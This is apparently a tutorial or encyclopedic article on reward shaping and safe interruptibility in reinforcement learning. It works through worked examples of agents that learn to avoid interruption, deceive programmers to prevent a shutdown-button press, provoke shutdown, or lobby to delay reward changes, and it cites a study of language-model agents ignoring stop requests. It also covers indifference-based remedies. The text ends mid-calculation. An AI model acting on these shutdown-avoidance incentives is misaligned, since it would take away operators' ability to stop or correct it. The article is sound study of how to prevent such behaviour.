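# Reward Shaping Theory and Interruptible Reinforcement Learners

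## Reinforcement learning and what interruption does to it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its supervisors sometimes have to stop it or take over its controls, which usually reduces the reward it collects. The agent can therefore learn to avoid its supervisors. Reward shaping, a separate branch of the field, studies what happens when designers add extra rewards to a task, usually to speed up learning, and which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. A simple proposal connects the two subjects by giving the agent extra reward to replace what it loses when interrupted.

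*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles for AI agents. The principle requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. However, when Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, put stop requests into the recorded work of seven language-model agents, the least compliant one failed to stop in 11.7% of cases on one set of tasks, with stated reasons ranging from unfinished work to doubts about who had sent the request.

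### The basic model

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards multiplied by powers of γ:

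r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes distant rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a task ends with a reward of 1. That reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

V*(s) is the best achievable expected return from state s. Q*(s, a) is the best achievable expected return when the agent first takes action a in s. Their difference, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its magnitude is the expected return an agent loses by taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*.

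The agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate these values from experience. It could wait until an episode (one run of the task) is over and add up the rewards. Many methods use bootstrapping instead: they put the learner's own value estimate of the next state in place of the rewards not yet seen. Two classic update rules work this way. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, Q-learning makes the change

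Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

and Sarsa makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Q-learning and Sarsa both move the old estimate a small step, set by the learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. To value that state, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate there, whether or not the agent goes on to take it, while Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another, such as one that tries random actions to explore, which makes it an off-policy method. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its experiments and mistakes.

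When an episode ends, there is no next state to value, so both rules use zero instead. This is correct for a finished task, because no reward remains. But if somebody switches the agent off halfway through, the rules still use zero, and the learner treats the interrupted task as if it had been completed.

### Shutdown and override

An interruption is an outside intervention that either ends the agent's episode (shutdown) or temporarily replaces its actions (override). *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates overrides of a drone whose learned policy proposes a rate of turn at each step. During an interruption, the drone instead receives commands from a supervisor, representing a remote pilot or an onboard safety system. Afterwards, the policy resumes from the state in which the manoeuvre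 left the drone. The paper builds on a model from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), in which the action the agent executes can differ from the one its policy selects.

Overrides and shutdowns affect learning differently because they produce different data. An override still produces an ordinary transition, with a state, an executed action, a reward and a next state, and the episode continues. An off-policy rule can attribute the poor result to the forced action and leave its estimate of the agent's own best action unchanged. It cannot isolate the effect of a shutdown this way, because the last transition ends the episode with a future value of zero, and Q-learning updates on it as it would on any other transition.

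Shutdown changes what an agent learns even when the agent can't affect it. Suppose that shutdown occurs with probability p at every step. The agent receives a future reward only if it is still running, so its best policy is to act as if its discount factor were γ(1 − p). A 5% chance of shutdown per step lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.94. A reward fifty steps away then keeps less than 5% of its value, down from about 60%. The agent will therefore drop long projects for short ones.

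### The robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the best-known example. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more to the owners. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it in, and the robot gets no reward for the trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The interruptions, meant to protect the robot, have in effect changed its task, so a robot that learns from them will stay indoors, even though the owners still want the boxes brought in and never changed the reward for doing so.

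(The sums come out only if one counts by the trip. In the diagram that goes with the story, going outside takes a step of its own with reward 0, so a trip earns 1 in the time in which sorting earns 1.2, and a robot that maximised its return would stay in even in a dry country. Also, the story speaks of shutdown, but the robot carries on working once it is back inside, so in the terms used above the rescue is an override.)

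A second example by Orseau and Armstrong lacks that complication and is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in s₁, and γ is 0.5.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | 1 | the agent moves to s₂ |
| s₁ | b | 0.9 | the agent stays in s₁ |
| s₂ | a | 1 | the agent's own choice |
| s₂ | b | 0 | an interruption forces this action with probability θ |

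In the uninterrupted task, the best policy always chooses a and earns 1 at every step, which gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 from either state. A policy that always chooses b in s₁ never leaves that state and earns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Choosing b once and a from then on gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so Q*(s₁, b) is 1.9 and the advantage of b in s₁ is −0.1. Choosing b loses far more in s₂, where it earns nothing. The best return from the next step is still 2, so Q*(s₂, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the advantage is −1. Each forced b in s₂ therefore reduces the agent's return by 1 compared with the best it could have earned in the uninterrupted task.

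Now let the operator interrupt at least half the time, so that θ ≥ 0.5. The policy that always chooses a still earns 1 on the first step. On the second step, in s₂, it earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if it earned the maximum of 1 on every later step, those steps would add only γ²/(1 − γ) = 0.5. The total of 1.75 is a ceiling, and the true value lies below it because further interruptions will come. If both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁, for instance, the value v of the policy satisfies

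v = 1 + 0.5 [ (1 − θ) + 0.5v ],

which gives v = 2 − 2θ/3. At θ = 0.5 that is about 1.67, and it drops below 1.8 as soon as θ passes 0.3.

Staying in s₁ is still worth 1.8, because no interruption happens there. The policy that was best without interruptions is now the worse of the two, so an agent that maximises its return under interruption will always choose b. This earns 0.2 less than the best policy would on the original task. An operator might easily miss the loss, because an agent that never enters the interruptible state never needs interrupting.

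Deep reinforcement learning agents can learn this kind of avoidance in practice. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid where the agent must pass through a corridor cell to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time, that cell freezes the agent until the episode ends, and the agent loses one point per step. Pressing a button off the direct path disables the mechanism. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy agent, did not.

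### Why a fixed payment fails

Adding a fixed bonus for being shut down, or a fixed penalty if the agent seeks shutdown too much, does not generally remove its incentive to influence whether it is shut down. The usual setup already gives shutdown a fixed reward of zero. Leike and colleagues point out that unless the agent's expected future reward happens to be exactly zero, it can do better by preventing shutdown when that expectation is positive or by causing shutdown when it is negative. Choosing another fixed reward only changes how much future reward the agent must expect before it prefers to keep running.

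*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves, for a simple model, that an agent can have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown if the payoff for shutting down is too low, and to cause it if the payoff is too high. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again, collecting a fixed payoff c if the button is pressed and it shuts down. Suppose the agent expects 10 if it carries on, and the chance of a press is 50%. If it doesn't interfere, its expected payoff is 5 + 0.5c. Suppose it can also deceive the programmers and cut the chance of a press to 10%, but then earns 9 instead of 10 if it carries on. Deception has an expected payoff of 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, with the same reduction from 10 to 9, provoking a shutdown is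 better than not interfering whenever c is above 10.25.

Between the two thresholds, either trick would lose the agent more reward than it gains. As the tricks use up less reward, both thresholds approach 10, and in the limit only compensation equal to the value lost removes the incentive for both tricks. Too much compensation is no safer than too little. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants to be shut down and cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

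A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley derives the same two outcomes without assuming that the agent adds up rewards. In Thorstad's restatement (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026), an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality will prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. Thorstad observes that some natural replies to the theorem reject one of these conditions, that the agent cares only about the results of its meddling and not about the meddling itself. A reward maximiser meets this condition unless its reward function penalises meddling. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties because they give the agent a reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover.

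A matching payment generally has to vary with the state in which the agent is interrupted, because the value lost depends on that state. If the agent could still have earned 10 from one state and 2 from another, a flat payment of 6 makes it avoid interruption in the first and seek it in the second. The payment has to match the state's value in the uninterrupted task, which the interrupted agent may seldom observe. Orseau and Armstrong instead asked which learning rules keep interruptions from affecting the agent's estimates, so that it comes to act as if no further interruption would ever happen.

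Whether changing the reward can do the same job depends on two conditions. Some change must make the interrupted learner choose as the uninterrupted one would in every state, and the learner must be able to estimate that change itself from experience that the interruptions have already altered. A designer who knew V* in every state could specify the change directly, but would then have little need for a learner.

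## Potential-based shaping and the term left over when an episode ends

Designers usually add rewards to a task because the original reward is too rare to learn from. A delivery robot rewarded only for delivering parcels may wander for hours before it delivers one, so its designer also gives it a small reward for getting closer. These added rewards can change what the agent learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

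Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and illustrates the trap with a short row of positions. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this. If the positions are scored 0, 3, 6 and so on, the bonus for each move is then the new position's score minus the old one's, so a round trip earns no net bonus.

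### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, made this cure general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward of each transition from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They prove that this addition, called potential-based shaping, is policy-invariant, meaning that the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. This holds for any transition probabilities and original rewards.

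The proof follows an endless trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels against the second term in the next, so after N steps only γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

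The same argument works from any state and after any first action, which gives

Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) and V*′(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s),

where the prime marks the shaped task. Subtracting one from the other shows that the advantages do not change at all: A*′ = A*. Klassen notes that the identities hold for every policy and not only for the best one, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original.

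In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, γ is 0.5 and V* is 2 in both states. If the designer sets Φ = 2 everywhere, shaping adds 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 to each reward, so the four rewards 1, 0.9, 1 and 0 become 0, −0.1, 0 and −1. These are the advantages of the four actions. Whenever Φ = V*, an action's expected shaped reward is its reward plus γV*(s′) − V*(s), averaged over the possible next states, which equals its advantage, Q* − V*. An agent could then pick the best action from the next reward alone.

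For this reason, designers try to choose potentials that approximate V*. In one grid world from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of −1 and a fifth of all moves go in a random direction. The paper's estimate of V* is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Shaping rewards can still be positive along a loop. A loop of k steps that starts and ends in s adds (γ^k − 1)Φ(s) to the return, discounted to the start of the loop. This amount is positive if Φ(s) is negative. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore corrects the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The agent gains nothing by looping, because any other endless path from the same start collects the same total shaping reward.

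### What the necessity clause rules out

The second half of the theorem applies when F does not have the potential-based form for any Φ. As an appendix to *Robusta* (2021) restates it, there then exist transition probabilities and an original reward function for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

The reason, in outline, is that an F of any other form gives different totals to at least one pair of endless paths from the same state. Suppose the total is 2 higher for the first path than for the second. One can then build a task in which the agent chooses between these paths and the original reward is 1 higher for the second, so adding F changes the agent's choice from the second path to the first.

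So no other form is safe for every transition function, but many other additions are safe in particular tasks. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes the qualification "unless further assumptions are made". In the two-state example, a bonus of 0.05 for action b in s₁ is not potential-based, yet the agent still chooses a, because the value of b is 0.1 lower. With a bonus of 0.15, it would choose b. The designer can tell a harmless bonus from a harmful one only by knowing the advantage, which is the kind of quantity the agent was supposed to learn.

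Partial knowledge of the task often doesn't give a designer more safe ways to shape the reward. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible. The designer of a grid world, for instance, may know that the agent cannot jump between distant cells but not where the walls are. They prove that potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only safe addition in this case, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each.

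Other methods aim to preserve the optimal policy under different assumptions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's own value estimates to correct each bonus so that a worse action cannot overtake a better one. Bahrpeyma points out that this guarantee assumes training settles on stable policies. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any ordinary reward function into potential-based form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

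The theorem also implies that anyone who infers rewards from optimal behaviour alone cannot distinguish two reward functions that differ by a shaping term.

### Shaping as a first guess

Q*′ = Q* − Φ describes the end of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what happens on the way there. Take two Q-learners. One starts with some table of estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Now give both the same sequence of experiences. The shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

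r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the unshaped learner in proportion to

r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so by induction the tables always change by the same amounts and stay exactly Φ(s) apart. Because that gap is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Greedy choice and the usual exploration rules work this way. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related methods.

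Shaping with a fixed potential thus gives the learner an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects. The proof needs a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. The equivalence fails for potentials that change during learning, even when policy invariance still holds. The result also doesn't cover an agent whose choices depend on the absolute level of its estimates, such as one that gives up when every estimate falls below a threshold.

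Even a good potential does not guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learner the ideal potential, Φ = V*, on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. An optimal action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero in this set-up, so estimates that start too high make the agent try every other action first, and estimates that start too low can make it settle for an action it tried early.

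The equivalence also has a gap at the end of an episode, when both learners replace the next state's value with zero. The unshaped learner loses the whole term γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)], while the shaped learner loses only its max term and still receives γΦ(s′) as part of its reward. The two therefore differ by γΦ(s′) on every final step, and further experience does not correct the difference because the shaped learner receives it as reward each time. Müller and Kudenko conclude from the link with initial values that every terminal state must have zero potential.

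### When the episode stops

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same conclusion by stopping the telescoping sum early. If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the last potential has nothing to cancel against, and

shaped return = return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The term −Φ(s₀) still doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but the boundary term γ^N Φ(s_N) can, because the agent's actions help determine where and when the episode ends.

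In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two end states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10.

| End state | Reward | Potential | Shaped return | Shaped return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ | 990 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 |

The agent should choose g₂ without shaping, but shaping makes it choose g₁ whenever 1000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which is when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. Discount factors used in practice are nearly always far higher.

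Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but withdrew this proposal in the 2017 paper. Omitting that reward ends the sum one step sooner and leaves the term γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), so the same distortion returns if the states just before g₁ and g₂ have potentials of 1000 and 10.

His remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever a trajectory stops. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels the potential the agent had built up, whether positive or negative. In the example, the shaped returns become 0 and 100. A state's potential is set to zero only in episodes that stop there, and the state keeps its ordinary potential in any episode that passes through it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that this in effect makes the potential depend on time.

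The problem doesn't arise when there is no discounting and every end state has the same potential C, which is why it can go unnoticed. The boundary term is then C for every policy that finishes, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of these policies. Klassen's row of positions has a single goal, with a potential of 9, so it avoids the problem. With discounting, even a shared potential matters because γ^N C depends on N. A positive C then rewards the agent for ending the episode early, and a negative C rewards it for ending late.

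Sources differ over how to treat episodes that end at a time limit. Grześ sets the final potential to zero there too, as do Müller and Kudenko. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies navigation with a limited view, uses zero at goals and fatal states but keeps the ordinary potential at its limit of 324 steps. The resulting distortion is small because γ^324 is about 0.04, so shaping changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest potential.

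The correct potential for the last state, s_N, depends on the value the learner uses for that state. The learner's final update contains γ times the sum of the potential of s_N and the value it assigns to s_N in the shaped task. If the learner treats the time limit as a pause, it bootstraps from s_N, where the shaped value is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N). Adding the ordinary potential Φ(s_N) then gives the correct value, V(s_N). If the learner treats the stop as a real ending, it uses zero for the value, so the potential must also be zero. Using the ordinary potential with a value of zero leaves an error of Φ(s_N) in the sum, and using a zero potential with bootstrapping leaves an error of −Φ(s_N).

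Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, describe a drawback of the zero rule in tasks that give reward only at a goal. Under the rule, all episodes that begin in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, so the agent cannot tell from the returns which ones came close. They therefore drop the rule and run two learners on the same data. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The other, an off-policy learner, sees only the original rewards and provides the final policy. They prove that this second learner still converges to the optimal policy of the original task, since the shaped rewards affect only which experiences it gets.

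### How an endless episode repays the boundary term

The 1999 theorem and the 2017 example may seem to contradict each other, because a task that ends can be rewritten as one that never does. Jenner and colleagues do this in the standard way, by making each terminal state absorbing: the agent transitions from the state back to itself forever and earns no reward. The theorem applies to the rewritten task for any bounded potential, without requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states.

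The difference lies in what happens after arrival. Each step from an absorbing state g back to itself has a shaping reward of

γΦ(g) − Φ(g) = (γ − 1)Φ(g),

which is a small charge if Φ(g) is positive. Added up over all later steps and discounted back to the moment of arrival, the charges come to

(γ − 1)Φ(g) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −Φ(g).

Seen from the start of the episode, N steps before, that is −γ^N Φ(g), and it cancels the boundary term exactly.

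At γ = 0.99, an agent that enters g₁ in Grześ's example receives a shaping reward of 990 and then a penalty of 10 at every step forever. The discounted sum of those penalties is 1000 at arrival and 990 one step earlier, so they cancel the shaping reward. For g₂, the shaping reward of 9.9 is likewise cancelled by a penalty of 0.1 per step. The full returns are therefore 0 for g₁ and 100 for g₂, as in the original task.

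If the software ends the episode on arrival, the agent keeps the 990 shaping reward and never receives the penalties that would have offset it. Running the simulation a little longer would not help much, because the penalties accumulate slowly. At this discount factor, the agent would have to stay in the end state for another 228 steps before g₂ had the higher return again. Setting Φ(g) = 0 removes the excess reward immediately.

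(Ng and colleagues did allow for end states in undiscounted tasks, where they left the shaping reward undefined once the agent is in the absorbing state. Grześ objects that the potential of that state still enters the reward for the step that leads into it.)

### Interruption as an unplanned ending

A designer who knows the zero rule will apply it at the goal and at any other state where the task is meant to end. But a shutdown can end an episode in any state, usually one partway through the task whose potential has not been set to zero. If the training code computes the shaping reward for that last transition as usual, and the learner then treats the future value as zero, the agent keeps γ^N Φ(s_N) as an unintended reward for being shut down, or as an unintended penalty if the potential is negative.

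Suppose a robot can reach its goal by an unwatched route, for a reward of 8, or by a watched route, for a reward of 10. On the watched route there is a 10% chance that somebody shuts it down in a state x, and it then gets no reward. It can also go to x deliberately and be shut down for certain. Each choice ends the episode in one step, and there is no discounting. The designer has set the potential to zero at the goal but not at x. If we omit Φ(s₀), which is the same for all three choices, the expected returns are 8 for the unwatched route, 9 + 0.1Φ(x) for the watched route and Φ(x) for going to x deliberately.

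| Choice | Φ(x) = 0 | Φ(x) = −15 | Φ(x) = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched route | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Watched route | 9 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Seek shutdown | 0 | −15 | 15 |

When Φ(x) = 0, the robot takes the watched route. If Φ(x) is below −10, it avoids being watched, and if Φ(x) is above 10, it tries to get itself shut down.

Both harmful potentials can come from the same advice. If x lies 12 cells from the goal, the distance formula from the 1999 grid world gives it a potential of −12/0.8 = −15. A designer who prefers positive numbers might add 30 to the potential of every state except the goal, which raises x's potential to 15. Without interruptions or discounting, this does not change how routes compare, because shaping rewards between ordinary states stay the same and the step into the goal loses 30 on every route. Testing the robot without interruptions would therefore not reveal whether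 it had acquired either motive, or which one.

A constant bonus for every step is an example of this. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10 in every state, including the last. The boundary term is then −10γ^N, so a shutdown near the start reduces the agent's return by almost 10, and a very late one by almost nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, similarly warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer trajectories or delayed termination. Those generated rewards do not follow the potential-based form, so the theorem would not apply to them even in an endless task.

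Interruptions are worse than time limits because they can come earlier, when the final state's potential is discounted less. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 324 steps leaves 4% of that potential in the return, while a shutdown after ten steps leaves 90%. An agent that can influence when people interrupt it, and in which state, can therefore influence the size of the leftover term.

Overrides don't cause this problem, because the episode continues. Replacing the agent's action changes the next state, but the potentials along the path still cancel. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including those that a supervisor's interventions produce, so shaping preserves the optimal policies of the interrupted task.

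The zero rule does the same for shutdowns, if the training code applies it to every shutdown. The robot's three returns go back to 8, 9 and 0, their values in the interrupted task without shaping. The rule does not remove the incentive that kept the warehouse robot indoors, because that incentive comes from the interrupted task itself.

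## Compensation for interruption written as a terminal potential

The compensation that would remove this incentive was developed separately from reward shaping. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals its makers do not fully understand, and a guard ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. If the AI would lose any utility by being destroyed, it has a reason to seize the explosives before it does anything else. Armstrong proposed altering its utility function, which scores every possible course of events, so that an explosion scores as well as a successful defection. The AI would then gain nothing by seizing the explosives, and the guard could still set them off.

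### Adjusting the utility function

The adjustment works on a chance event that decides whether the explosives go off. Take all the possible futures that share the same history up to that event, and split them into those with an explosion and those without. Futures without an explosion keep their utility u. Each future with an explosion gets

u − (average utility with an explosion) + (average utility without one),

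where both averages run over futures with that same history. If the averages are 0 and 10, every explosion gains 10. The explosions then also average 10, so the agent gains nothing by making one more or less likely, and it still ranks one explosion against another as it did before. The adjustment varies with the history, which a flat payment cannot do. The designer has to be able to calculate with u but doesn't have to understand it.

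Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant and the agent cannot predict the result. If the agent could predict it, one of the averages would come to zero divided by zero. A random event also keeps the comparison fair. If the explosion depended on the guard's suspicions, the futures without an explosion would tend to differ from those with one in whatever had made the guard suspicious, and their average would not show what the agent had lost in the futures with an explosion.

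*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the method from destruction to a change of goals. In one example, an agent gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask which goal is right, and it already knows the answer will be cake. It avoids asking because it would then bake one cake, worth 1 to it by then, whereas without asking it would cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

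The remedy adds two terms when the agent's utility function changes from u to v:

new utility = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked).

E denotes the expected value. As before, a random process can stop the signal from causing the change. This rarely happens, and the last term refers to the case in which it does. In the example, asking now gives 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as not asking.

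Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u alone until the change and v alone after it, so it does not prepare for the change. Suppose the agent could raise u by 5 today or by 8 tomorrow, and knows that its goals will change tonight. It will wait, even though tomorrow it will no longer care about u and will do nothing to raise it, because the last term credits it with the 8 it would have gained.

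The agent plans as if the change could not happen, even though the method gives it no false belief and it may know that the change is coming. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) accordingly describes ignorance and indifference as equivalent in a certain sense. Carey and Everitt (2023) find the same in *Human Control* when they write utility indifference as an algorithm. Until the shutdown instruction is due, the agent optimises its normal objective on the assumption that no such instruction will come.

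### The corrective reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, applied these ideas to reinforcement learning and distinguished three design goals. The first is to make the reward depend on some event without giving the agent a motive to bring the event about. The second is effective disbelief, where the agent acts as if an event could never happen. If the agent cannot affect the event's probability, a designer can achieve this by setting the agent's total reward to the same constant whenever the event occurs, so that the agent's choices affect its reward only when the event doesn't occur. The constant replaces everything the agent earned in that episode, including what it earned before the event. A fixed reward for shutdown does not have this effect, because it leaves those earlier rewards in place. The third goal is a seamless transition,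 in which the agent pursues one reward function up to a certain time and another afterwards, and does nothing beforehand to prepare for the switch or prevent it.

The running example is a robot at a concert. It first works at the door, giving wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people are old enough, and a person's looks correctly indicate whether they are two times in three. At the door, the robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans also check 1% of people, and the robot loses 1 if a check finds that it judged wrongly. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

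If the robot maximises the sum of both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. That earns 0.99 per person on average, while going by people's looks earns about 0.50. The designer wants it to care only about the door while it is at the door. So just after the switch from the old reward function R to the new one R′, the robot receives a single corrective reward,

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h).

Here h is the history up to that point and π is the agent's policy. V*(R, h) is the highest total reward the agent could have expected if R had stayed in force, and V(R′, π, h) is the total reward it now expects under R′.

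A person with a wristband is worth 1 to the robot at the bar, and the subtracted term cancels that 1, so only the door reward distinguishes one policy from another. The door reward averages −1/300 per person if the robot judges by looks and −1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so the robot judges by looks. At the bar it still serves everyone who has a wristband, because C is already fixed by then.

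Theorem 17 of the paper proves this in general. The agent maximises R′ + C, so before the switch its expected total is

E[R′] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, π, h)].

The last term is the average of what the agent will expect under R′ when it reaches the switch. That average equals what it expects under R′ now, so the last term cancels the first. This leaves E[V*(R, h)], the value of following π up to the switch and the best policy for R from then on. This value is highest if π is optimal for R up to the switch. After the switch, no action can alter C, so the agent maximises R′.

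The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent knows the true model of its environment, and both terms of C are true expected values, whereas a learner would have only estimates. The switch happens at a time step fixed in advance, and C is zero at every other step. Armstrong and O'Rourke also call the arrangement unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting C.

### Changes at any time

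People do not interrupt a machine at a time step fixed in advance. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, dropped that assumption for an agent in a discounted MDP. Its operators can upload a new reward function whenever they like. Each time they do so, in some state s, the agent receives a balancing term

V*_old(s) − V*_new(s),

where each value is the best return from s if that reward function stayed in force forever. Holtman proves that the agent then always chooses the action it would choose if its present reward function were never going to change. The proof covers all transition probabilities and discount factors, as long as the input terminal works as designed, but the agent must still know the MDP.

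In Holtman's toy example, the agent runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars worth 2 each or ten electric cars worth 1 each. After its sixth step, people will change the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying to delay the change. In simulations of 25 steps, an agent without the balancing term lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was powerful enough, the change never happened. The agent with the balancing term never lobbied at any of the eight levels of lobbying power, including zero.

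In a factory that runs forever with γ = 0.9, petrol cars bring in 20 per step under the old rewards, for a value of 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Electric cars bring in 10 per step under the new rewards, for a value of 100. The agent receives the difference, 200 − 100 = 100, as compensation when the rewards change, so it gains nothing by delaying the change.

The post *indifference and compensatory rewards* expresses all these forms of compensation as the agent's value under its old reward function and policy minus its value under the new ones. This formula covers both kinds of interruption. A shutdown replaces the reward function with one that is zero from then on, so the second value is zero. An override keeps the reward function but replaces the policy for one or more steps.

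### Two tasks with different transitions

Potential-based shaping also adds differences of state values to the reward, so one might hope that it could supply the compensation. In its policy-invariant form it cannot. Go back to Orseau and Armstrong's two-state task, with interruptions in s₂ half the time, and let both actions there lead back to s₁. In the interrupted task, the agent does best by always choosing b in s₁, which is worth 1.8. Choosing a once and acting optimally afterwards is worth

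1 + 0.5 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.8] = 1.7.

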